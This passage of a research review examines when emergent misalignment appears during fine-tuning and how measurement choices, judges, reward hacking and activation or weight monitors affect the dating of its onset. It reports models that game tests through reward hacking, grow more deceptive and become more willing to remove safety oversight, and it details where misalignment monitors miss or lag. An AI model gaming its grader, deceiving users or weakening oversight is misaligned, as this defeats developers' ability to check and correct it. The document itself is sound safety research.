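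They say this would give 18 to 22 checkpoints of warning, or 36 to 44 steps. But the onsets they report, at step 2 and steps 14 to 16, are only six or seven checkpoints apart, which would give about 200 examples of warning at 16 examples per step. They also didn't test whether stopping at that point helps.

False alarms are a bigger problem. In the mathematical runs, hallucination passed 60 with almost no malice. Hallucination increases with any amount of fine-tuning, benign or malicious, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's account of the model trained on bad car advice. A developer would therefore need to compare any rise with a benign run before treating it as a warning. Bad medical answers also presumably contain false claims, so some of the early fabrication is probably the narrow behaviour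 itself.

### Malice and incoherence

On the prompts that tested for malice, coherence fell by 25% in the medical runs and by less than 3.5% in the mathematical runs. So the runs that produced malicious answers also did the most general damage to the model, and a judge may rate some garbled answers as malicious.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code. After only 5 to 10 steps, the models became mildly incoherent and started to score as misaligned. One model trained on harmless Python functions, asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, suggested urinating on it every morning "to assert dominance". Benign datasets had nearly as strong an effect as bad ones. When they excluded checkpoints that exceeded their limits on incoherence, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. An internal feature that was strongly active after training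 on synthetic bad advice was also mostly inactive in these models. They concluded that the early misalignment was probably a different effect from emergent misalignment.

It can't account for most of what Park and colleagues saw, because their normal medical data didn't produce it and scores of 31 and 47 are high. It could still have raised the scores somewhat or moved the apparent onset a few steps earlier. Any onset within the first 10 or 20 steps needs a coherence check and a run on benign data.

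### Reward models after ten steps

A reward model scores another model's answers, and developers use the scores to train that model. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter reward models to prefer harmful advice over sound advice. They used 1,000 pairs of answers from either medicine or finance, in 63 steps of 16 pairs, and tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight subjects. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful answer higher.

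| Reward model and training subject | Prefers harm at step 10, trained subject | Prefers harm at step 10, all eight subjects | Prefers harm at step 63, all eight subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, medicine | 24.2% | 8.1% | 87.6% |
| Llama-based, finance | 3.0% | 3.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen-based, medicine | 3.0% | 0.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen-based, finance | 0.0% | 0.3% | 95.7% |

After 160 pairs, at step 10, the models had barely begun to learn the narrow preference, and it had barely spread. That counts against the idea that broad change comes before the task is learned. The results don't show whether the trained subject flipped before the others, because almost all of the change happened between the two checkpoints. The learning rate was still warming up for the first five steps, so by step 10 the models had received only about a fifth of the run's cumulative learning rate.

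The Llama-based model originally rated sound answers 37 points above harmful ones on average, but by step 10 this gap had already shrunk to 8 or 9 points. Puri and Prakash also trained a control to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. Its gap ended at 3 points, but it still preferred the sound answer in about 90% of pairs. Most of the early narrowing was therefore a general effect of fine-tuning a reward model, though only training on the harmful data went on to raise the average score of harmful answers above that of sound ones.

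Puri and Prakash did not use these reward models to train other models, so it is unknown whether those models would have acquired the preference. When they trained the underlying language models on the harmful answers alone, 1.2% to 8% of the models' answers to Betley and colleagues' open questions were misaligned.

### Slower onset in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Wang and colleagues plotted misalignment over one reinforcement learning run and one supervised run, which used ready-made answers, as the runs described so far did. Misalignment appeared in far fewer steps in the supervised run. A standard supervised run in their paper lasts only about 94 steps, with 6,000 examples in batches of 64.

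Supervised steps carry more information than reinforcement learning steps, because a ready-made answer specifies the next token at every position, whereas a grade is a single number for the whole answer. The model must also write a bad answer before the grader can reward one, and a well-behaved model seldom does. Puri and Prakash describe an experiment in which Jørgenvåg and colleagues overcame this slow start with a short round of supervised training. After that, reinforcement learning caused stronger misalignment than supervised training on the same number of samples. A late onset in reinforcement learning may therefore reflect the time the model takes to find the rewarded behaviour.

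The OpenAI comparison also involves two different models, GPT-4o in the supervised experiments and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in the reinforcement learning ones. The comparison supports the direction of the difference, but the ratio of the two step counts means little.

During the reinforcement learning runs, models rewarded for wrong advice or insecure code became steadily more misaligned but also less coherent, so Wang and colleagues reported the last checkpoint with under 5% incoherent answers, or 15% by a looser count. A model that stays coherent for longer therefore trains for longer before its misalignment is measured, and differences between subjects may partly reflect differences in training duration. The run that rewarded wrong health advice collapsed without reaching a high reward or becoming misaligned, although supervised training on wrong health advice did misalign GPT-4o. This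 is consistent with spread depending on learning the narrow behaviour, though a single failed run is weak evidence.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a reward without doing the task properly. Wang and colleagues studied a model from the o3-mini family that learned to hack the tests on programming problems about 80% of the time by the end of training. The model showed no open malice, scoring 0% on their main misalignment questions. But deception, which is closely related to cheating, increased during training, as the model more often gave confident answers to questions it could answer only with tools it lacked. It also became more willing to remove safety oversight. A copy trained on the same kinds of problems with a stricter grader became less deceptive. Wang and colleagues compared the two copies at the same training step, so extra training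 alone can't explain the difference.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute used open models to try to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which learning to hack rewards led to broad misalignment. They trained four models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters on programming tasks with three exploitable flaws. In some runs, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In others, the prompt didn't mention the hacks, but the model had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them.

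All four models learned to hack in most of the prompted runs, but only the two Olmo models did so after training on the documents alone. Broad misalignment was much less consistent. The average misalignment rate over six tests was 4.0% to 6.4% in the worst prompted runs and 5.7% to 12.8% in the document runs where the model learned to hack. In the run with the highest average, the misalignment rate on one test, Frame Colleague, was 65%, which accounted for almost 11 of the 12.8 points. The same model gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions.

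These rates are limited evidence about duration because Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint only in that one run. In the others, they tested a single checkpoint from just after hacking had peaked. This would detect misalignment that grows as the model learns to hack, but miss any that develops later. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, misalignment often began after the model had learned most of the skill. If the same is true of hacking, some of the low rates could come from testing too early.

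In other cases, some of the misalignment was there before reinforcement learning started. The synthetic documents alone significantly raised the average score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model and the largest GPT-OSS model. For these two models, counting steps from the start of reinforcement learning would give the wrong onset. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misalignment in a control run where the hacks were disabled, which makes its high score harder to attribute to hacking.

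Even extensive reward hacking may leave much of the default persona unchanged. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 hackable environments. The model took harmful actions to obtain reward but otherwise stayed aligned.

### Why the onsets differ

Converting steps into examples makes the supervised studies easier to compare.

| Study | Training data | Model size | Onset in steps | Examples seen by then |
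|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Bad medical answers | 7B | 14 to 16 | About 220 to 260 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Reckless medical advice | 4B to 671B | Last safe step 4 or earlier | 512 or fewer |
| Betley and colleagues | Insecure code | 32B | About 40 | 800 or fewer |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Insecure code | 30B to 671B | Last safe step 8 to 36 | About 1,000 to 4,600 |
| Park and colleagues | Bad mathematical answers | 7B | 160 to 186 | About 2,600 to 3,000 |

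Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs have the earliest onset measured in training steps, but Park and colleagues' may have the earliest measured in examples, because the batch sizes differed so much. By either measure, medical advice misaligned models sooner than code or mathematics did.

Model size does not explain this gap. Schreiber and Goldstein used the same 12 models for medicine and code, and Park and colleagues' small model changed about as early as their very large ones. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports only a weak tendency for misalignment to increase with size across nine models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, all of which became misaligned on every dataset. In reinforcement learning, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* tested 11 models of at most 14 billion parameters and found that larger size protected against harm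 in some environments and increased it in others.

The learning rate is a serious confound between studies. In OpenAI's experiments with human-written data, changing the learning rate or batch size changed how many steps the models took to become incoherent and misaligned, but left the effect otherwise the same. A difference between step 14 in one laboratory and step 40 in another may therefore be partly due to different settings. Settings are less likely to explain the gap between medicine and mathematics within Park and colleagues' study, as long as they used the same ones for both. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 29 schedules, the learning rate also seemed to shift learning and misalignment together.

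#### Subject and form

As in Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs, misalignment may seem to appear early because the test questions resemble the training data. About 23% of Wang and colleagues' 44 questions were about health, and another 14% were about dangerous activities. But wrong advice about car maintenance, law or mathematics misaligned GPT-4o about as much as wrong health advice did, so a shared subject can't be the main reason.

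A shared form may matter more. In all these datasets, someone asks for help and the assistant gives bad advice in prose, which it could also do on many of the test questions. Puri and Prakash's reward models fit this explanation. After training on one subject, they preferred harmful advice in 55% to 100% of pairs in each of the other seven. On pairs written for Betley and colleagues' open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama-based versions preferred the harmful answer only 17% or 37% of the time. If preferences shift gradually during training, they should flip first on questions similar in form to the training data. Puri and Prakash tested the open questions only at the end of training, but running those questions on their saved checkpoints could test this prediction.

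The OpenAI result also casts doubt on Park and colleagues' explanation of their mathematics result, that the rigidity of formal reasoning prevents malicious answers. OpenAI's mathematical data included questions such as how to use Lagrange multipliers and what their drawbacks are, with wrong explanations as answers. Mathematics in this form evidently can misalign a model. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the form of the data or from the models, since GPT-4o is presumably much larger than Park and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

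#### Strength of the data

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000 examples. With health advice, 25% bad examples (1,500) were enough to misalign GPT-4o, while code needed 75% (4,500) for even a mild effect, so bad health advice looks about three times as potent. The comparison holds the model and dataset size fixed, but it favours health because many of the test questions are about health. Models trained on code also tend to answer with code, which the grader doesn't count as misaligned.

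In the code mixtures, the score for writing vulnerable code rose above its baseline at a lower share of bad data than the broader scores did. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that narrow misalignment may emerge slightly before broad misalignment. But this order comes from comparing finished runs with different shares of bad data, and early checkpoints may not follow it. A model that has seen only 1,500 bad examples differs from one that has also seen 4,500 good examples, which counteract the bad ones.

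Park and colleagues' mild and strong medical data provide a cleaner test because the subject, model and questions stayed the same. Malicious answers began within a step or two of each other in the two runs, but the score at step 20 was 50% higher with the strong data. Within this range of severity, worse data raised the level of misalignment much more than it changed when misalignment began.

Weak data can also make it impossible to tell when the spread began. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a judge could not distinguish insecure code from its control. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time at step 180 and 4% at step 375, averaged over three seeds, compared with 6% for the control at step 180.

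Datasets can also differ in less obvious ways, such as answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model jumped as soon as the model trained on risky data, and training on good data then seemed to protect it against being misaligned again. The experimenters noticed that their safe financial answers were much longer than the original ones. Once they controlled for length, they could misalign the model again. None of the comparisons between medicine, code and mathematics rules out an effect of answer length.

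#### The trait measured

The onset of spread depends on which trait is measured, even within the same runs. Park and colleagues measured hallucination and malice on the same checkpoints of their medical runs, and hallucination began at least 12 steps before malice. That gap is small compared with the one between their medical and mathematical runs, but it covers nearly all the training before malice began in the medical runs. A study that counts false statements as misalignment will therefore report an earlier onset than one that counts only harmful intent.

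Researchers would need to train the same model on advice and on code to separate these explanations, keeping the learning rate, batch size and answer length the same and measuring both the narrow skill and several traits at each checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein came closest, but they measured learning differently for code and medicine, so it is unclear whether medical advice spreads before the model has mastered it or is just quicker to master.

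## How the choice of measure moves the date of onset

An onset is the first checkpoint at which a test detects spread, and spread may begin well before that. The delay depends partly on how many answers researchers collect. If a share $p$ of a model's answers is misaligned and researchers sample $n$ of them independently, the chance that they see no misaligned answer at all is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

At a misalignment rate of 1%, a sample of 100 answers contains no misaligned ones 37% of the time. This falls to 1.8% with 400 answers, and to 0.07% with the 720 that Schreiber and Goldstein collected from each model. But at a rate of 1 in 10,000, even a sample of 720 contains no misaligned answers 93% of the time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies how to estimate probabilities too small for sampling, though only for behaviours that consist of a single token.

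The formula assumes independent answers, but several answers to the same question are not independent. Suppose a model always misbehaves on 1% of possible questions and never on the rest. A test with eight random questions would miss this misbehaviour 92% of the time, however many answers the researchers sampled for each. A test with 240 random questions would miss it 9% of the time. So 720 answers to 240 questions are much more likely to detect such misbehaviour than 720 answers to eight.

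Seeing a few misaligned answers isn't enough either, because harmless fine-tuning can also produce them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music. They trained another copy on 200 correct answers with a scatological theme, such as manure or stool samples. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 5.9% of the first model's coherent answers and 4.5% of the second's counted as misaligned. Some of this may be measurement error. Hao and Andrews, in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, also found misaligned answers from a small Qwen model fine-tuned on benign data, but after reading the answers they concluded that the standard method overestimates the effect.

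A baseline like this makes small changes much harder to detect. A few hundred answers will usually reveal a rise from zero to 1%, but an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6% requires about 8,000 answers from each of the two models. Schreiber and Goldstein's significance test against a secure-code control guards against false onsets, but it can date real ones late because small rises may not reach significance.

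### Gradual changes that look sudden

Most studies have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 and count it as misaligned if the score is below 30. This cutoff can make a steady decline in scores look like a sudden jump in misalignment. In the following invented example, the average score falls by 10 points every 50 steps, and individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

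| Step | Average score | Answers below 30 | Chance that 100 answers include none below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | under 0.001% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 70 | 0.003% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 60 | 0.13% | 87% |
| 150 | 50 | 2.3% | 10% |
| 200 | 40 | 16% | almost 0% |
| 250 | 30 | 50% | almost 0% |

A researcher who plots only the share of misaligned answers would probably date the onset to step 150 and describe a sharp rise afterwards. By step 150, the average score has already fallen by 30 points. Raising the cut-off from 30 to 40 would move the onset of the same run to step 100.

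Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. They replotted such results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. That doesn't make every jump an artefact of the measure. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Gu and colleagues on how models learn facts, which found sharp transitions even in loss, a measure with no cut-off. Those transitions appeared across model sizes and data mixtures, though, not across the steps of one training run.

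Schreiber and Goldstein's results are some evidence of a real jump in the spread of misalignment. They compared average ratings without applying a cut-off to individual answers, and in one DeepSeek-V3.1 run the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. The model's internal preferences could still have changed smoothly, since a model may write a bad answer only once that answer has become more likely than the alternatives.

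Researchers can measure such preferences directly by giving the model two prepared answers to a question, one misaligned and one aligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) defines the preference as

$$S = \frac{1}{|y^m|}\log P(y^m \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^a|}\log P(y^a \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y^m$ and $y^a$ are the misaligned and aligned answers, and the bars denote their lengths in tokens. A rise in $S$ can show up long before the model writes anything misaligned. It doesn't say how often the model will do so, however, and the experimenters measured that separately.

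The extra sensitivity also brings false alarms. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the first training step moved a similar measure towards the misaligned answers even when the data was ordinary chat. The first-step reading predicted how the model's preference between answers would shift on each group of test questions over 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But most of that correlation reflected how easily the answers to each question moved under any training, including training on the harmless version of the code.

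### Judges and incoherent answers

Judges tend to reuse a few round numbers. The judge in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Whether a score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned therefore matters a great deal. Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same answers with two judges, both with and without counting 30 as misaligned. The answers came from their own two models and from a model that another group had trained on legal data.

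| Training data | Judge | Misaligned if below 30 | Misaligned if 30 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 12.9% |
| Scatological | GPT-4o mini | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Scatological | GPT-5 mini | 5.2% | 7.2% |

If a study dated onset to the checkpoint where misalignment passes 5%, the model trained on unpopular tastes would not have reached onset by one of these measures and would be well past it by the other three. Gupta and colleagues recommend averaging the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. With GPT-4o mini, this gave the same rate under both rules (32.7% for the legal model). Averaging removes the problem of ties at 30, but the choice of judge still matters.

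Comparisons within a study are much safer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) recalculated the effect of a later training stage in 75 runs, using five cut-offs from 20 to 40. Misalignment fell in more than 96% of the runs at every cut-off. But a researcher can be right about whether misalignment rose or fell and still get the date of onset wrong, because the date depends on when the rate crosses a particular level.

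The rate also depends on coherence, because researchers usually leave out incoherent answers. Of the 1,200 answers from Gupta and colleagues' model trained on unpopular tastes, 918 were coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned. That is 5.9% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers. If coherence falls during a run, the measured rate can rise even though the number of misaligned answers stays the same. The measured rate can also miss the first malicious answers if they are too incoherent to count. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* requires a coherence score of at least 70, where most studies use 50, so it would count fewer of these early answers.

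### Answer length and "instant" realignment

*An Emergent Mirage* shows how a property of the data can produce a misleading date of recovery. The experimenters took 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases. Some runs went from risky to safe and back to risky data, while others started and ended with safe data. They trained either a single rank-1 LoRA adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. At each tested checkpoint, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions.

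When the experimenters switched the model's training from risky to safe data, misalignment dropped sharply by step 5, after 40 examples. The drop was much slower once they matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers, and the apparent protection against later misalignment also disappeared.

The experimenters didn't establish why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples provide more training than 40 short ones. If that explains the effect, the model did change fast for its number of steps. Alternatively, the model may have learned to write long answers, which the judge scored as more aligned, making the measure misleading. The study covers one model and mainly one dataset, though the experimenters saw similar trends with medical advice.

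They also looked for signs of the change in the training process itself. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* had reported a sharp transition during training, visible in the weights. One possible sign is a spike in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the current batch pushes on the weights. Another is a turn in the path of the adapter's weights $v$, measured as

$$\cos\left(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\right).$$

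This is −1 if the weights move in a straight line around step $t$ and +1 if they reverse direction.

Neither measure reliably marked the change in behaviour. In the first risky phase, both spiked at around step 200, but the spike in the path did not match the misalignment rates. In later phases, the path had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. Gradient norms were generally lower on safe data, but this difference separates the two datasets rather than dating the change in behaviour. The comparison is weakened because the experimenters set the turn in the rank-1 adapter against misalignment rates from the rank-32 runs, although they report the same irregular pattern in both set-ups.

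### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

A single misalignment rate can also hide a change that has already happened. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each of the 104 resulting models for eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The test has 3,202 items, and for each fine-tuned model they removed any item on the same subject as its training data.

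They measured each behaviour as a share of the room it had to get worse. If $r_b(M)$ is the rate of behaviour $b$ before fine-tuning and $r_b(M')$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}.$$

A rise from 60% to 70% therefore gives the same shift, 0.25, as a rise from zero to 25%. This matters most for deception, where the original models already had rates of 46% to 70%.

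For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. These controls barely shifted, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain most of the effect.

Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. But it shifted discrimination by 0.18, meaning that the models more often picked out a person by demographic group when the text gave no basis for it. Training on bad mathematical answers also produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but shifted deception by 0.31. A researcher who relied on the eight questions would have found no onset with either dataset.

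The usual rate is still a fair guide to the overall amount of change. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. It is a much weaker guide to which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

Some of these shifts may reflect lost competence rather than prejudice, since a less competent model might guess at an ambiguous question. Domingues and colleagues therefore tracked general ability, which fell by 6.7 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest average shift. Coherence also fell, by 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B, which leaves fewer answers to score, and those may be unrepresentative.

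Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B seemed the most resistant, with average shifts of 0.001 and 0.079. Two of the datasets directly taught hallucination and sycophancy, so Domingues and colleagues could check whether the models had learned those behaviours. Qwen3.8-27B had learned neither, and Gemma-4-31B had shifted by only 0.01 and 0.05, while most of the other models shifted by more than 0.4. The check is coarse, since it rests on 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy, but it suggests that these two models showed little spread largely because they had learned little of what they were trained on. All the models trained for one epoch at the same learning rate, and a longer run might change the ranking.

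Domingues and colleagues tested only finished models, with one seed each, so their results don't show the order in which the behaviours change. The results do imply that a run can have several onsets, as Park and colleagues' medical runs did for hallucination and malice.

### Warnings from inside the model

Activations or weights might reveal spread before sampled answers do. Wang and colleagues found an example in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, many of which people can interpret. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in their main comparison.

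When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became substantially more active with as little as 5% bad data. Sampled answers showed misalignment only at much higher shares of bad data. The feature was also more active in the reward-hacking model that had scored 0% on the main misalignment questions.

This is a warning across datasets, though, not across training steps. The models trained on 5% bad data finished their runs without measurable misalignment. The signal was a correct and early indication that the data wasn't clean, but it would have been a false alarm for someone deciding whether to stop the run, unless further training would eventually have misaligned the model. Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

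The method needs access to activations and a trained autoencoder for the model. It also needs examples of the misbehaviour, because Wang and colleagues chose the feature by checking which features changed misalignment when amplified or suppressed. Without misalignment questions, they could still find the feature among the 100 that increased most, but they don't know whether that check would work for an unknown problem. They also warn that a standard autoencoder may no longer suit a model after a long fine-tuning run, which would limit the method in the runs where duration matters most.

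#### Monitoring from checkpoint to checkpoint

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did test timing. They took four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found a direction in the activations for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction:

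$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right) \cdot d_t ,$$

where $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average activation at checkpoint $k$ and $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$. A statistical model then used the seven numbers to predict the misalignment rate. They fitted it on four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others, treating a rate above 6% as dangerous.

| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
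|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the change in weights, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the change in weights, total | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The poor result for training loss is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that misalignment rises as loss falls. Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitors on datasets they had not used for fitting, and the same loss can correspond to very different amounts of misalignment on different datasets.

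The trait monitor was accurate but seldom early. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the measured rate passed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Checkpoints were 10 steps apart, so a lead of a few steps would often go undetected. Nghiem and colleagues had also fitted the monitor to predict the current misalignment rate, so there was no particular reason to expect an early alarm. Fitting it to the rate several checkpoints later would be a fairer test of early warning. As it stands, the monitor can be used to decide with little effort which checkpoints to put through a full behavioural test.

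The monitor also needs labelled training runs for calibration, and the calibration doesn't always transfer. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same type of monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint until Nghiem and colleagues refitted it on that model's own runs. It then missed 16%. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, it missed about 22%. It failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and refitting didn't fix that.

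#### Monitoring the weights

Fierro and Roger (2025) monitor the weights instead. As Schreiber and Goldstein describe it, they compare the weight update from fine-tuning with a direction in weight space associated with misalignment:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{(\theta_t - \theta_0)\cdot d}{\lVert\theta_t - \theta_0\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

A rising value can reveal misalignment during training without sampling answers. The method needs access to the weights and a suitable direction $d$, and the evidence so far comes only from 7-billion-parameter models.

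This is compatible with the negative result in *An Emergent Mirage*, which measured whether the path of the weights turned but not what it turned towards. In Nghiem and colleagues' activation measurements, neither the direction nor the size of the movement was enough alone to distinguish benign from dangerous training. Their Llama and Gemma models moved in almost the same overall direction after both kinds of training, and only the size of the movement differed. But size could also mislead. When they trained models on dangerous sports advice and on safe answers to the same questions, the safe version moved Llama's activations 72% as far along the trait directions as the dangerous version did. Yet across the four models, at most 0.5% of answers were misaligned after the safe training, compared with 7% to 26% after the dangerous training.

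Someone who doesn't know what misbehaviour to look for has no direction to compare against. *Watch the Weights* (2025) avoids this problem by extracting the main directions of the weight change, then tracking activations along them while the model is in use and flagging values outside the normal range. This could catch a behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but it monitors a model after fine-tuning, so it would not date the onset.

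## Experiments that change the learning rate, the schedule or the objective

Checkpoint experiments can't separate the effect of training for longer from the effect of fitting the training data more closely, because later checkpoints have had more steps and usually have a lower training loss. Changing the learning rate helps, since two runs of the same length can then end at different losses. If misalignment follows the loss, the number of steps matters only because it lowers the loss.

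### Misalignment and training loss

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several kinds of bad data, including insecure code and bad advice about medicine, finance or car maintenance. Their finding that misalignment usually rises logarithmically as training loss falls amounts to

$$\text{misalignment} \approx a - b\log L,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the dataset. Every halving of the loss then adds the same amount of misalignment. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 counts for as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4, although it looks much smaller on an ordinary loss curve. The pattern was not universal. When Phi-4 trained on financial advice, for example, its loss dropped quickly and then levelled off.

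The dataset also affects how much broad misalignment training causes. Zhang and colleagues paired chemistry questions from an online forum with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer. Both versions caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Wang and colleagues had found that human-written data can make a model mildly incoherent and raise its misalignment score, which may be why even the upvoted answers had an effect.

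Zhang and colleagues compared their 29 schedules, looking for one that fit the data equally well with less misalignment. Each run lasted about 300 steps. Some schedules lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve after a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps, with or without restarts that raised it again. Others raised and lowered it in repeated cycles. A sudden rise in the learning rate might move the weights from one solution to another that fits the data equally well but makes the narrowly trained behaviour spread less.

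To detect such a solution, they defined the Max Score Difference. If run $A$ has training loss $L_A$ and average alignment score $s_A$ on a scale of 0 to 100, then

$$\text{Max Score Difference} = \max_{L_A < L_B}\,(s_A - s_B).$$

This is the largest margin by which any run was better aligned than a run with a higher loss. A large margin would suggest that some schedule had found a better solution.

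| Test questions | Number of questions | Max Score Difference, alignment | Max Score Difference, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues' eight, in three formats | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Questions about harm | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Questions about harm | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The values are large only on the small tests. The 29 runs form 406 pairs, and the measure uses only the most extreme pair, so random error in the scores inflates it. Sampling noise alone should shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so going from 24 questions to 320 should reduce it by a factor of about 3.7. The values on the questions about harm shrank by a factor of seven to ten. Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on the measure with a small test.

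The measure also excludes near misses. A schedule that improved alignment by 30 points but left the loss 0.1% higher would not count as an improvement, although most developers would accept that trade.

The search also covered effectively fewer than 29 distinct schedules, because cyclic schedules with the same learning rate produced almost identical loss curves and the cosine runs converged by the end despite their different starts. Nearly all the runs probably produced badly misaligned models, since the average alignment score was 38 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 18 on the 320 questions about harm. The experiment therefore compares degrees of severe misalignment in one model trained on one dataset, and it can't show whether a schedule delays the onset of misalignment.

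Among these runs, loss predicted alignment well, with a correlation of 0.84 on the questions about harm and 0.51 on the 200 general questions. The number of steps can't explain this, because it barely varied. The distance the weights moved might explain it, since Zhang and colleagues used peak learning rates that differed by a factor of three. Separating these explanations would take runs that reach the same loss after different amounts of weight change.

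### GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate

Schreiber and Goldstein seem to have found a learning rate that reduces misalignment while preserving task performance, which Zhang and colleagues could not find. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default learning rate, and it kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. The alignment gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale.

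The size of the reduction is a little uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the two GPT-4o versions have average alignment scores of 77.0% and 90.4% at the default learning rate. If these percentages come from the same ten-point ratings, the gap between them was 1.34 points and the low learning rate removed about 58% of it, which is still a large improvement for a loss of 2.3% of the skill.

The two findings can both be true because they measure learning differently. Zhang and colleagues compared runs by training loss, while Schreiber and Goldstein compared them by how insecure the model's code was. Suppose a model already writes insecure code 98% of the time when its loss is 0.4, and further training halves the loss to 0.2. The skill score can rise by at most two percentage points, but on a logarithmic curve misalignment rises by as much as it did when the loss fell from 0.8 to 0.4. Stopping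 at 0.4 would keep nearly all the skill and avoid a good deal of the misalignment, even if misalignment follows the same curve throughout training.

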